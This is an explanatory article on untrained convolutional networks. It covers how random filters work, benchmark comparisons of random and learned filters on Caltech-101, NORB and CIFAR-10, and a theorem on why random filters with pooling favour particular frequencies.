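# Untrained convolutional networks as image priors and texture generators

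## What an untrained convolutional network is and how it is used

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that applies the same small filters at every position of its input, usually in several successive layers. The filters normally start as random numbers, which a training algorithm then adjusts using many example images until the network does some job well, such as naming the object in a photograph. In an untrained convolutional network, the filters have learned nothing from a dataset, but the network can still be useful. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) starts from a 2009 result on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs for testing object recognition. A classifier working on the output of completely random filters got 53% right on average, compared with 54.2% when the filters were trained. Researchers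 have since used untrained networks to generate textures, to restore damaged pictures, and as a control for claims about trained networks. The word "untrained" varies slightly in meaning among these uses.

### The parts of the network

A filter, or kernel, is a small array of numbers (its weights), often three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, usually with a constant on top. That gives one number. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the sum. The grid of results is a feature map. A filter of width k fits into an image of width n at n − k + 1 places, so the map comes out slightly smaller than the image unless the designer pads the border with zeros. (Strictly, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* points out, this operation is cross-correlation,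 and a true convolution would flip the filter first. For random weights the flip makes no difference worth worrying about.)

A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, called channels. A colour photograph has three channels to begin with. A filter in a later layer has a separate slice of weights for each incoming channel, and the layer adds the slices' results into one map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) illustrates this with a layer that turns two input maps into three output maps. With 3 × 3 filters, this takes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. A 1×1 convolution uses filters that cover a single pixel, so it mixes the channels at each position without combining neighbouring pixels.

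The network then applies a nonlinearity to each sum, usually the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger linear filter. Pooling then summarises the responses in each neighbourhood by their maximum, average or sum of squares. It generally moves in steps of two pixels, which halves the width and height of the map.

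Many networks also normalize: they subtract a mean from each channel and divide by a standard deviation. With batch normalization, the common method, a finished network uses averages stored during training, so it is not obvious what an untrained network should use. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) tried both natural choices. One version kept the default values, mean 0 and variance 1. The other set the averages by passing 50 batches of small photographs through the network, without changing the filters. Both count as untrained, although the second version's averages come from images.

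The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. It is three pixels wide after one 3×3 layer and five after two, and pooling widens it much faster. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) used the network VGG-19 with random weights. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers of 3×3 filters and five pooling layers, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output.

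Random weights normally come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derives a standard deviation of √(2/n) for this distribution, where n is the number of inputs that feed one response. A 3×3 filter has n = 9 on a greyscale image and n = 576 on 64 channels, which gives standard deviations of about 0.47 and 0.06. Each rectified layer multiplies the variance of the signal by roughly n/2 times the variance of the weights, so this choice keeps the signal's variance roughly constant across layers. With half that weight variance, the signal's variance would fall to 1/65,536 of its original value after 16 layers. The shape of the distribution seems to matter less. Saxe and colleagues found that uniform, Laplacian and Gaussian weights classified equally well in their single-layer networks, as long as the distribution was centred on zero.

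Training usually means gradient descent. Dive into Deep Learning gives a small example using a picture of a black band on a white background. A hand-made filter, (1, −1), turns the picture into a map of the band's vertical edges. Training starts with two random weights in place of the filter. Each step compares their output with the map and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. After ten steps, the weights are 0.99 and −0.99. Training a large network follows the same procedure with millions of weights, while a random-weight network keeps the random weights it started with.

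### A random filter worked by hand

In this example, the image is six pixels square, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The filter beside it has nine weights, drawn from a zero-centred Gaussian and rounded.

```
image               filter

0 0 0 1 1 1         -0.5   0.2   0.6
0 0 0 1 1 1          0.3  -0.6  -0.1
0 0 0 1 1 1         -0.4  -0.3   0.4
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
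```

All rows of the image are the same, so the response depends only on the filter's column sums, which are −0.6, −0.7 and 0.9. At the far left, the filter covers only dark pixels and the response is 0. One step to the right, its last column covers bright pixels and the response is 0.9. With two columns on the bright half, the response is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, and with all three it is −0.4. Every row of the 4×4 feature map is therefore 0, 0.9, 0.2, −0.4. The rectifier changes −0.4 to 0. Taking the maximum over each 2×2 block then gives a 2×2 map in which each row is 0.9, 0.2, and the largest value is at the edge.

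If the image is turned on its side, with dark above and bright below, the responses depend on the filter's row sums (0.3, −0.4, −0.3). From top to bottom, they are 0, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.4, and the rectifier sets them all to zero. This random filter therefore responds to an edge in one orientation but not to the same edge rotated by 90 degrees. Another random draw would respond most strongly to a different direction, and a layer of 64 random filters contains a mix of these directions.

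This filter is still a poor edge detector. The weights of the hand-made filter (1, −1) add up to zero, so its output is zero on any uniform surface. The nine weights here add up to −0.4, so a bright uniform surface gives a negative output, which the rectifier happens to set to zero. If the sum had been positive, the filter would have responded to a blank white wall.

### What the architecture fixes before any learning

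Whatever the nine weights are, each response depends only on a small patch of the image (locality), and the same nine weights are used across the whole image (weight sharing). A fully connected layer that turned a 32×32 greyscale image into a map of equal size would need 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a little over a million. The Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, attribute this reduction in weights to an explicit assumption that the inputs are images. Such an assumption is an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others before any data arrive. Fully connected networks lack this bias, and *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) notes that replacing a convolutional network with a fully connected one of the same expressive capacity takes more data, more computation and a larger model.

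Weight sharing brings translation equivariance, which means that shifting the image and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it and then shifting the output, or F(Shift(X)) = Shift(F(X)). If the edge in the example moves one pixel to the right, the rectified rows become 0, 0, 0.9, 0.2, which is the old pattern shifted one place to the right.

Pooling breaks this equivariance. Moving the edge by one pixel changes the pooled row from 0.9, 0.2 to 0, 0.9, a jump of a whole cell, while moving it one more pixel leaves the row unchanged. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains this by splitting max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which preserves equivariance. The second discards every other result, which preserves equivariance only for shifts that are a multiple of the step. Each further pooling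 layer with a step of two doubles the smallest shift for which equivariance holds.

Invariance is the stronger property that the output does not change when the image shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that, ignoring effects at the borders, a network has this property whatever its weights if every layer moves one pixel at a time and the last step adds up each feature map over the whole image. In the example, the rectified row adds up to 1.1 both before and after the edge moves one pixel, while the pooled row's total falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Networks in practical use subsample a good deal. In InceptionResNetV2, for example, the layers' step sizes multiply to 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one translation in 3,600. In some of their tests on trained networks, a one-pixel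 change altered the top prediction up to 30% of the time. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, report that a different way of subsampling keeps the classification perfectly consistent under shifts, even before training.

The architecture also makes a random network describe an image at both fine and coarse scales. In VGG-19, one step in the feature map after the fifth pooling layer corresponds to 32 pixels of the image, so a 3×3 filter covers a tiny area in the first layer but a large region in the last layers.

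Parts of a network other than its sliding filters can also create such built-in biases. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks of several designs compute with random weights. Even in plain networks without convolution, some levels of complexity were much more common than others. Whether the networks favoured simple functions depended on their use of rectifiers, layer normalization, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. "Architecture" therefore has to include the nonlinearity and normalization as well as the size and arrangement of the filters.

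### Four uses, and what each of them optimizes

The Caltech-101 figure comes from the simplest arrangement, fixed random features with a trained readout. The filters keep their initial values, and the experimenter trains a classifier on their output with labelled images. Only the classifier's weights are optimized, along with anything the experimenter picks by trial, such as the size of the filters. This can work partly because of a property that isn't specific to images. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random linear projections approximately preserve the distances between points, so examples that were far apart tend to stay apart. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) cites the lemma as background to a current version of the idea, which uses features from untrained networks to find abnormal examples. It rightly adds that preserving geometry does not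 guarantee that the anomalies will stand out.

A network with fixed weights can also be used to generate images by optimizing their pixels. Kun He and colleagues started from white noise and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the network's feature maps matched those it produced for a photograph. For textures, they instead matched Gram matrices, which are tables of the products between pairs of channels, summed over all positions. The weights of their standard network were not purely random, though. For each layer, they drew several random sets of weights and kept the one that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, so the filters were selected using an image even though they were not trained by gradient descent.

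*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) uses a generator network, which takes noise as input and outputs an image. Starting from random weights, the method fits all of them to a single damaged picture while keeping the noise fixed. "Untrained" here means that no dataset was involved, although the weights are no longer random after fitting.

Finally, an untrained network can serve as a baseline for a trained one on the same test. Its filters keep their random values, so its performance cannot be due to training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example with pictures of cats and cars. After each network's features were reduced to two dimensions, a picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 78% of the time with trained features and about 62% with untrained ones. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%. On other measures,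 untrained networks score near the minimum. They did so, along with raw pixels and random noise, when Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for ways of grouping objects that recur across 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

An untrained network is a useful baseline only if the test is sound. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that untrained networks matched activity in the human primary visual cortex better than trained ones did. Leutenegger later traced the advantage to a convention in the analysis, under which the brain data kept a pattern common to all the images. Removing the pattern cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005 on a correlation scale.

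### Three places a structure can come from

If an untrained network shows structure, such as a preference for edges, a convincing texture, or a unit that seems tuned to faces, that structure could come from the architecture, the input images, or whatever was still fitted.

Nothing was fitted in the worked example. The edge came from the image, since any filter gives a uniform map on a uniform image. The filter's preference for a direction came from its random weights, and the architecture ensured only that the same preference applied everywhere. When a network has a readout, much of the accuracy can come from the readout alone. Saxe and colleagues report that a classifier on raw pixels, with no filters, reached 72.6% on a greyscale set of object photographs. The contribution of random filters is only the accuracy they add to that baseline.

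A network cannot run without starting weights, so the line between architecture and weights is a little blurred. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) points to methods that optimize only the starting weights, so that the same architecture learns new tasks from far less data. Starting weights can therefore carry their own inductive bias. In a random-weight network, the bias attributed to the architecture comes from both the architecture and the rule for drawing its weights.

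According to *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), training on natural images produced visual closure, the tendency to treat a broken outline as a whole shape, and training on corrupted images prevented it. This suggests that the images are responsible. But the same network showed a weaker effect before any training, clearly different from zero, which the study attributes to the initial architecture and weights. Separating these sources requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed, for instance by scrambling the images or giving every position its own random filter. Even then, the separate contributions may not add up to the whole effect, because a filter that slides across an image is useful only if the image contains something that repeats.

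## Random filters on the object-recognition benchmarks of 2009 to 2011

The network that scored 53% on Caltech-101 had a single stage of random filters. With a second random stage it reached 62.9%, less than three points below the best trained version of the same network. Between 2009 and 2011, groups at New York University, MIT, Harvard and Stanford tried to work out how much of a recognition system's accuracy came from its learned filters and how much from the rest of the system. They mostly used the same three labelled image datasets.

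### The three collections

Caltech-101 contains photographs in 101 categories. Most show one object, fairly large and near the middle. Researchers usually train on 30 images per category, about 3,000 in all, and test on others. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

NORB contains photographs of toys from five categories, such as cars and animals, taken with a pair of cameras from many angles and under different lighting. It suits the problem that LeCun (2006) sets out in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, which is to assign objects to broad categories despite changes in pose, illumination and clutter. The easier version, normalized-uniform, centres the toys on a plain background. The jittered-cluttered version shifts their positions and adds distracting backgrounds.

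CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32×32-pixel colour images, with 5,000 training images per class. Saxe and colleagues converted these to greyscale for most of their experiments. They also took the left-hand image of each NORB pair and shrank it to 32×32. Their scores on these reduced sets are not comparable with scores on the originals.

### Two random stages on Caltech-101

The 62.9% comes from *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009). The first stage of their network applies 64 filters of 9×9 pixels to a greyscale image. It then passes each response through a tanh function, takes the absolute value (their form of rectification), normalizes the contrast locally and averages over neighbourhoods. The second stage does the same to the first stage's output and produces 256 maps. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, then learns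 the categories from labelled images.

In 2011 the same group wrote a follow-up, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, posted in 2016), which gives the dimensions of a network with this layout. The input is 143×143 pixels, and each first-stage map is 135×135. Averaging over 10×10 windows in steps of five reduces each map to 26×26. Each second-stage map combines 16 randomly chosen first-stage maps, applying a separate 9×9 filter to each. After another round of averaging, the 256 second-stage maps are 4×4, so the classifier receives 4,096 numbers per image.

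Jarrett and colleagues compared four ways of setting the filters:

| Filters in both stages | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|
| Random, then fixed | 62.9% |
| Learned without labels, then fixed | 63.7% |
| Random, then trained with labels | 64.7% |
| Learned without labels, then trained with labels | 65.5% |

The unsupervised method, Predictive Sparse Decomposition, learns filters that can rebuild image patches from a few active responses at a time. It scored 0.8 points higher than random filters. Training with labels gave a gain of 1.8 points, and combining the two gave 2.6. The follow-up reports a margin of ±1.0 for the best of these systems, so the 0.8-point gain may not be meaningful.

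The shortage of labels helps explain why training the filters gained so little. A network of this size has about 337,000 filter weights, and supervised training has to set them from some 3,000 labelled images, so much of what it learns could be peculiar to those images. Every version of the system also needs a classifier on top, with about 414,000 weights, but fixed filters add no further weights to fit.

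### What the random filters needed around them

Accuracy with random filters depended heavily on the processing that followed them. Without contrast normalization, it fell from 62.9% to 33.7% according to Jarrett and colleagues' results table, or 35.1% according to their text. With average pooling and neither rectification nor normalization, it fell to 8.8%.

Rectification before averaging keeps positive and negative responses from canceling. If a filter's response alternates between +1 and −1 across a striped surface, the average is 0, the same as for a blank wall when the filter's weights sum to zero. Taking absolute values first makes the average 1 for the stripes and leaves it at 0 for the wall.

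The normalization module subtracts from each value a weighted average of its neighbours, over a 9×9 area and across all the maps. It then divides the result by the local standard deviation or a constant, whichever is larger. Jarrett and colleagues concluded in their follow-up that the module preserves information the classifier can use, even though it removes the overall strength of the signal. They recorded a network's output for a photograph, then started from a random image and adjusted its pixels until the output matched. The reconstructions looked more like the originals when the network included normalization. However, they showed only four examples, all from networks with learned filters.

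Removing normalization lowered accuracy in those learned networks by about five points, from 64.1% to 59%, while the random network of 2009 lost 29 points. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ somewhat in size and pooling, but learned filters seem to make up for a poor surrounding design in a way random ones can't.

The follow-up also tested a random system on CIFAR-10, which has far more labels. Two random stages reached 47.5% accuracy, while supervised training from the same kind of random start reached 70.5%. This gap of 23 points compares with 1.8 on Caltech-101. The extra labels may not explain all of the increase, because the CIFAR-10 network also used colour, a different nonlinearity and maximum pooling. Other random-filter systems did much better on the same images.

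### The encoder and the dictionary

In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) at Stanford varied almost every part of one such system, but did not test random filters. The system learned a set of features from small unlabelled image patches, computed those features across each image, and summed them over the image's four quadrants for a linear classifier.

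The ordinary design choices mattered a great deal. Computing features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least three percentage points, and computing them at every fourth pixel lowered it by at least five. More features helped every learning algorithm. Patches six pixels wide worked best overall, and whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between pixels, was crucial for the clustering methods.

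The best learning algorithm tested was also the simplest, k-means clustering, which groups similar patches and uses each group's average as a feature. With 1,600 features and a hard encoding, in which each patch activates only its nearest cluster, it scored 68.6% on CIFAR-10. A softer encoding, in which each patch has a graded response to every cluster that is closer than average, raised the score to 77.9%. Increasing the number of features to 4,000 raised it to 79.6%. Two more elaborate algorithms, sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines, reached 73.4% and 72.4% with 1,600 features.

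Coates and colleagues suggest that a very large number of nonlinear projections makes classes easier to separate with a linear boundary, regardless of how the projections were trained. If so, random projections should also do fairly well. Coates and Ng (2011) tested this in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* by separating the dictionary, which is the set of filters, from the encoder, which is the rule that turns a patch and a dictionary into feature values. Feature-learning methods normally combine the two.

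The simplest of their encoders, the soft threshold, multiplies the patch x by each filter D⁽ʲ⁾ and subtracts a constant α. It produces two features per filter, one for positive matches and one for negative:

max(0, D⁽ʲ⁾·x − α) and max(0, −D⁽ʲ⁾·x − α)

Sparse coding takes far more computation. For every patch x, it searches for the code s that minimizes ‖Ds − x‖² + λ‖s‖₁, where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes large or numerous responses. A third encoder keeps only the filter that best matches the patch.

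Coates and Ng combined these encoders with dictionaries of 1,600 filters. Some dictionaries were Gaussian noise. Some were patches cut at random from the training images and used as filters without further processing beyond normalization and whitening. Others came from learning algorithms, including sparse coding and orthogonal matching pursuit, which rebuilds each patch from a limited number of filters. Some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10, from cross-validation on the training set, were:

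| Dictionary | Single best match | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.8% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Random image patches | 70.1% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Learned by matching pursuit (up to 10 filters) | 70.7% | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The choice of encoder makes a difference of about eight points in every row. With the soft threshold, replacing noise with the best learned dictionary in the table gains 6.2 points. Replacing it with random image patches, which requires no learning algorithm, gains 4.9. Coates and Ng conclude that the choice of dictionary has little effect as long as the filters roughly cover the space of inputs. This fits the random patches but fits the noise less well. Although the patches are chosen at random, their weights come from photographs, so they contain image statistics that Gaussian noise lacks.

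The noise dictionary also relied partly on image data, since the system whitened the patches using their measured correlations and the experimenters chose the threshold by cross-validation. It still scored 73.2%, compared with 70.5% for the supervised two-stage network in the follow-up by Jarrett's group, although the two used different testing procedures. The 47.5% scored by the random version of that network therefore reflects its particular design and is a poor guide to what random filters can do on CIFAR-10.

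On the other benchmarks, the dictionaries ranked less consistently. On jittered-cluttered NORB with a sparse-coding encoder, random noise reached 93.8% accuracy, random patches 95.0% and learned dictionaries about 94%. A trained convolutional network had previously scored 94.4%. On Caltech-101 with the same encoder, noise reached 67.2% and random patches 72.6%, the same as a dictionary learned by sparse coding. But with the soft threshold, noise did better than random patches, 66.6% against 64.3%. The Caltech-101 systems took SIFT descriptors as input instead of pixels. These are hand-designed summaries of the edge directions around a point, so much of the feature extraction had happened before the random filters were applied.

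The number of labels also affected how much the choice of encoder mattered. Sparse coding and the soft threshold performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 with large labelled sets, but sparse coding was clearly better when labels were few. On STL-10, a similar collection with 100 labelled images per class, sparse coding scored 59.0% and the soft threshold 54.9%.

### Searching for an architecture

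If the design around the filters matters so much, searching over designs makes sense. Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, generated 7,500 three-layer models by drawing 52 design parameters at random, including the number of filters, the reach of the normalization and the form of the nonlinearity. They screened the models on telling computer-generated cars from planes, with 150 training images of each. In the batch whose full distribution they report, scores ran from chance, 50%, to above 80%. Only about one model in 500 did substantially better than the rest. The best models also did well on boats, animals and faces. The search took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles.

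The filters in this search were no longer random when they were tested, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for random filters. They started with random values, and each model then adapted them to unlabelled video, including clips from the television series *Law and Order*, by moving the best-matching filter closer to each patch of video. Saxe and colleagues report that random weights performed only slightly worse than pretrained ones in this family of models. They cite a personal communication from James DiCarlo, who co-authored the search, and *Beyond Simple Features*, a 2011 paper by Pinto and Cox that applied large-scale feature search to recognizing faces in unconstrained photographs. The published 2009 experiment supports the narrower conclusion that models with the same general plan differ enormously depending on their parameters.

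Saxe and colleagues directly compared random and trained filters in 11 single-layer architectures, which differed in filter size (4 to 16 pixels), the size of the pooling area (3, 5 or 9) and the step between filter positions (1 or 2). Each architecture had one version with random filters and another with filters learned first without labels and then fine-tuned with labels. Both versions had a linear classifier on top.

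Training improved every architecture. On greyscale CIFAR-10, a classifier on raw pixels reached 28.2% accuracy, the best random network 53.2%, and the best trained network 59.5%. Random filters in a good architecture therefore added 25 points over raw pixels, and training added about six more. But many trained networks did worse than a random network with different filter and pooling sizes.

Architectures that scored well with random weights also tended to score well after training. On both greyscale CIFAR-10 and the reduced NORB set, the three architectures with the best random scores included the one that scored best after training. Researchers can therefore use random weights to search for good architectures quickly. For a representative architecture on CIFAR-10, training and testing took 28.1 hours, while testing with random weights took one hour. The results vary considerably from one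 random draw to another, so Saxe and colleagues recommend averaging over several draws.

They then applied this to a two-layer network on CIFAR-10. They kept the second layer's design fixed and searched over the first layer's parameters using random weights, then trained the most promising candidates and compared them on separate validation images. Accuracy rose to 73.1%, from 70.6% with parameters they had picked from experience. The random versions were far less accurate than the trained ones, but they only had to rank the candidates roughly correctly for the search to work. They leave open whether the correlation holds in deeper networks with other nonlinearities.

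A search of this kind uses labelled images to choose the winning network's filter size, pooling area and step, even when that network's filters are random.

### The 95.2% on NORB

Random weights achieved their most striking score, 95.2%, on the normalized-uniform version of NORB. Saxe and colleagues took the best-performing architecture from earlier work on tiled convolutional networks, which relax weight sharing so that neighbouring positions can have different filters. They made it fully convolutional, increased the number of maps from 16 to 48, and left the filters random. The trained original had scored 96.1%, an earlier trained convolutional network 94.4% and a deep belief network 93.5%.

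Error rates are more informative than accuracies near the top of the scale. The random network got 4.8% of the images wrong and the k-means system of Coates, Lee and Ng got 2.8% wrong, so learned features in a good single-layer design removed about two fifths of the errors. The random network also had three times as many maps as the trained original, so the 0.9-point difference between them doesn't cleanly measure what training contributed.

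Saxe and colleagues concluded from this result that researchers who propose a learning algorithm should also report how the same architecture performs with random weights. Otherwise a good algorithm in a poor architecture can look worse than a mediocre algorithm in a good one. I think this is the most lasting advice from these experiments, and it takes very little work to follow.

### What these benchmarks could not settle

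Caltech-101 was a weak test of whether a system could recognize an object in different positions and poses. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) built a simple model of the brain's first visual area, V1, which they expected to do badly at real-world recognition. It outperformed the leading systems on a standard test of natural images. According to the later screening paper, Caltech-101 was one of the collections on which the model did this well, even though it has no mechanism for tolerating large changes in an object's appearance. If a system without that ability can score well, the random network's 62.9% is not evidence that random filters provide it. NORB varies pose and lighting, but in the normalized-uniform version the toys are centred on a plain background.

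The trained networks were also weaker than they could have been. In the follow-up by Jarrett's group, supervised training from random filters reached 65.4% on Caltech-101 with pooling over several window sizes. Adding a penalty that kept most responses near zero raised this to 69.0%, and the group's best system reached 70.6%. Systems built on SIFT descriptors had already reached 75.7%. The gap between random and trained filters in 2009 was therefore narrow partly because training methods did not yet improve the filters much. Saxe and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning after 80 iterations to save time.

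These collections were also too small to show what happens when training uses far more labels. The larger gap on CIFAR-10 already suggested that learned filters had an advantage, and on ImageNet, with more than a million labelled photographs, random filters perform far worse than learned ones.

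## Why random filters followed by pooling respond to particular frequencies

On greyscale CIFAR-10, random filters in a well-chosen single-layer network beat a classifier on raw pixels by 25 points. To explain results like this, Saxe and colleagues proved that if a network squares a filter's responses and adds them up over a neighbourhood, the input with the largest total is a regular pattern of stripes, even when the filter's weights are random. Shifting the stripes does not change the total. Saxe and colleagues suggested that this frequency selectivity and translation invariance contribute to the accuracy of random networks, because good recognition systems were already known to have both.

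### The square-pooling unit

A square-pooling unit covers a patch x of n×n pixels. The network places a k×k filter f at every position where it fits inside the patch, squares each response and adds up the squares:

p(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (f ∗ x)ᵢⱼ²

The weights of f are fixed, and only the patch varies. Doubling a patch's contrast quadruples p, so to compare patches fairly, Saxe and colleagues consider only those of unit norm, whose squared pixel values add up to 1. Pixel values can be negative, and zero is mid-grey.

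Ordinary convolution, also called valid convolution, stops at the edges of the patch. The mathematics is simpler with circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around from the right edge to the left and from the bottom to the top.

The theorem also uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a patch as a sum of waves, or striped patterns. Each wave repeats v times down the patch and h times across it, where v is its vertical frequency and h its horizontal frequency. Each wave also has an amplitude and a phase, which determines where the bright stripes lie.

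### The best input under circular convolution

Theorem 2.1 concerns the frequency (v, h) at which the filter, padded with zeros to n×n, has its largest amplitude. Unless that is the zero frequency, which is uniform brightness, a unit-norm input with the largest possible response is

x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ)

where m is the row, s is the column and the phase φ can take any value. The two frequencies together determine the direction of the stripes as well as their width, so the unit also prefers an orientation.

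We can prove this by writing circular convolution as a matrix C acting on the list of pixels x. Each row of C holds the padded filter, shifted by one place from the row before. (In two dimensions, C consists of blocks that follow the same pattern.) The unit's response is ‖Cx‖², which we maximize subject to ‖x‖ = 1.

Convolving a wave with a filter returns the same wave with a different amplitude and phase. If F(v, h) is the filter's Fourier coefficient at some frequency and X(v, h) is the patch's, the output's coefficient is their product. In matrix terms, the Fourier transform diagonalizes C. With suitable scaling it also preserves the sum of squares, so

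p(x) = Σ |F(v, h)|² |X(v, h)|², with Σ |X(v, h)|² = 1

The response is therefore an average of the filter's squared amplitudes, weighted by the patch's energy at each frequency. This average cannot exceed the largest squared amplitude, so the input that maximizes the response has all its energy at the filter's strongest frequency. The largest squared amplitude is the largest eigenvalue of CᵀC.

Because pixels are real numbers, a wave's complex Fourier coefficients must come in a pair, at (v, h) and (−v, −h), with the same magnitude and opposite phases. The filter has the same magnitude at both frequencies, so splitting the energy between them does not reduce p. The choice of phase does not affect p either, because p depends only on |X|². Transforming the pair back to pixels gives the cosine above.

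If several frequencies tie for the largest amplitude, mixtures of their waves do equally well. Saxe and colleagues covered this case in a 2010 version of the paper and noted that ties have probability zero when the weights come independently from a continuous distribution.

### An example with four weights

A one-dimensional filter with weights (3, −1, −2, 1), padded with zeros to length 8, has these squared amplitudes:

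| Frequency | Period in pixels | Squared amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | uniform | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 29 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The preferred input is a wave that repeats every four pixels, such as ½ × (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0). As the filter moves along this input and wraps around, its responses are 2.5, 1, −2.5 and −1, and then the same four again. Their squares add up to 29. This sum stays the same if the wave shifts by one pixel, which only reorders the responses, or by half a pixel, which changes their values.

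Random unit-norm inputs score 15 on average, which is also the sum of the filter's squared weights. A single bright pixel scores 15 and a uniform patch scores 1. A copy of the filter, (3, −1, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) scaled to unit norm, scores 23.9. This input gives the largest possible response at one position, but the unit sums over all eight positions, and the wave produces strong responses at more of them.

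The preference is fairly weak. The wave of frequency 3 scores 81% as high as the preferred wave. A filter with the weights (1, −0.01) also has a single preferred wave, but its response to that wave is only 2% above its average response. The theorem guarantees a sinusoidal optimum however flat the filter's spectrum is, so a striped optimal input isn't evidence that the filter is sharply tuned.

### Ordinary convolution

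Theorem 2.2 extends the result to the ordinary convolution that recognition networks use. Under the same condition on the zero frequency, some sinusoid produces a response within K/n of the maximum possible, where K = 4k³‖f‖² and ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

The two kinds of convolution differ only where the filter wraps around the edge of the patch, which happens for fewer than 2kn responses. A unit-norm wave spreads its energy over the whole patch, so no pixel exceeds √2/n in absolute value, and each squared wrap-around response is at most 2k²‖f‖²/n². Multiplying this maximum by 2kn gives the bound.

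In the example, ordinary convolution keeps only five of the eight responses. On such a short patch, the wave of period 4 scores between 14.5 and 21.75 depending on its phase, while the best input scores 25.4. A patch of 80 pixels allows finer steps in frequency, and the preferred wave then has a period of 3⅓ pixels and a circular response of 33.0. Ordinary convolution keeps 77 of the 80 responses, and the wave scores 31.8 ± 0.3 at any phase.

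The guarantee is too loose for networks of practical size. No unit-norm input can score more than k²‖f‖², so a bound of 4k³‖f‖²/n is informative only if n is greater than 4k. The networks that Saxe and colleagues tested had filters at least four pixels wide and pooled over at most nine positions in each direction. With a step of one pixel, a four-pixel filter and the largest pooling area cover 12 pixels, but the bound is informative only above 16. Their calculations for particular filters are better evidence. In an example with a 6×6 random filter on a 20×20 patch, the best inputs for the two kinds of convolution differed dramatically only near the border.

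### Stripes found by search

Jarrett and colleagues had seen such stripes two years earlier, in a network that the theorems don't cover. To find out why random filters worked, they took one stage of their Caltech-101 network, which takes absolute values instead of squaring, and used gradient descent on the input's pixels to find the input that most activated each pooled unit. For random filters, these inputs were noisy, faint oriented gratings, similar to those for learned filters. Shifted versions of each pattern gave similar activations. Jarrett and colleagues concluded that a small asymmetry in a random filter is enough to make the unit prefer an orientation.

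The theorems show why a network that squares its responses should respond most strongly to particular frequencies. The search suggests that a network using absolute values and normalization behaves in much the same way, although nobody had proved it. Because untrained units can also have striped optimal inputs, such an input does not show that a unit has learned to detect stripes, which matters for feature visualization.

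### Removing the shared filter

To test whether this analysis was related to accuracy, Saxe and colleagues built networks that applied a different random filter at each position. They used the same 11 architectures in which they had compared random and trained filters, and changed nothing else. They averaged over ten random draws of each kind of network on the reduced NORB set and five on greyscale CIFAR-10.

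Removing the shared filter lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on NORB and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. The networks without convolution were still much more accurate than raw pixels, which gave 72.6% on NORB and 28.2% on CIFAR-10. Saxe and colleagues noted in the 2010 version that some architectures did equally well on CIFAR-10 with or without convolution. Their preliminary experiments suggested that the remaining accuracy came from the small size of the filters and the form of the nonlinearity.

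The explanation does not easily account for this result, because most of the advantage over raw pixels survives a change that disrupts both properties in the theorems. A unit that pools over unrelated filters has no single spectrum to select a frequency, and its total generally changes when the image shifts. The test may understate the value of invariance, since the toys in this version of NORB are centred and a classifier has little need to tolerate shifts.

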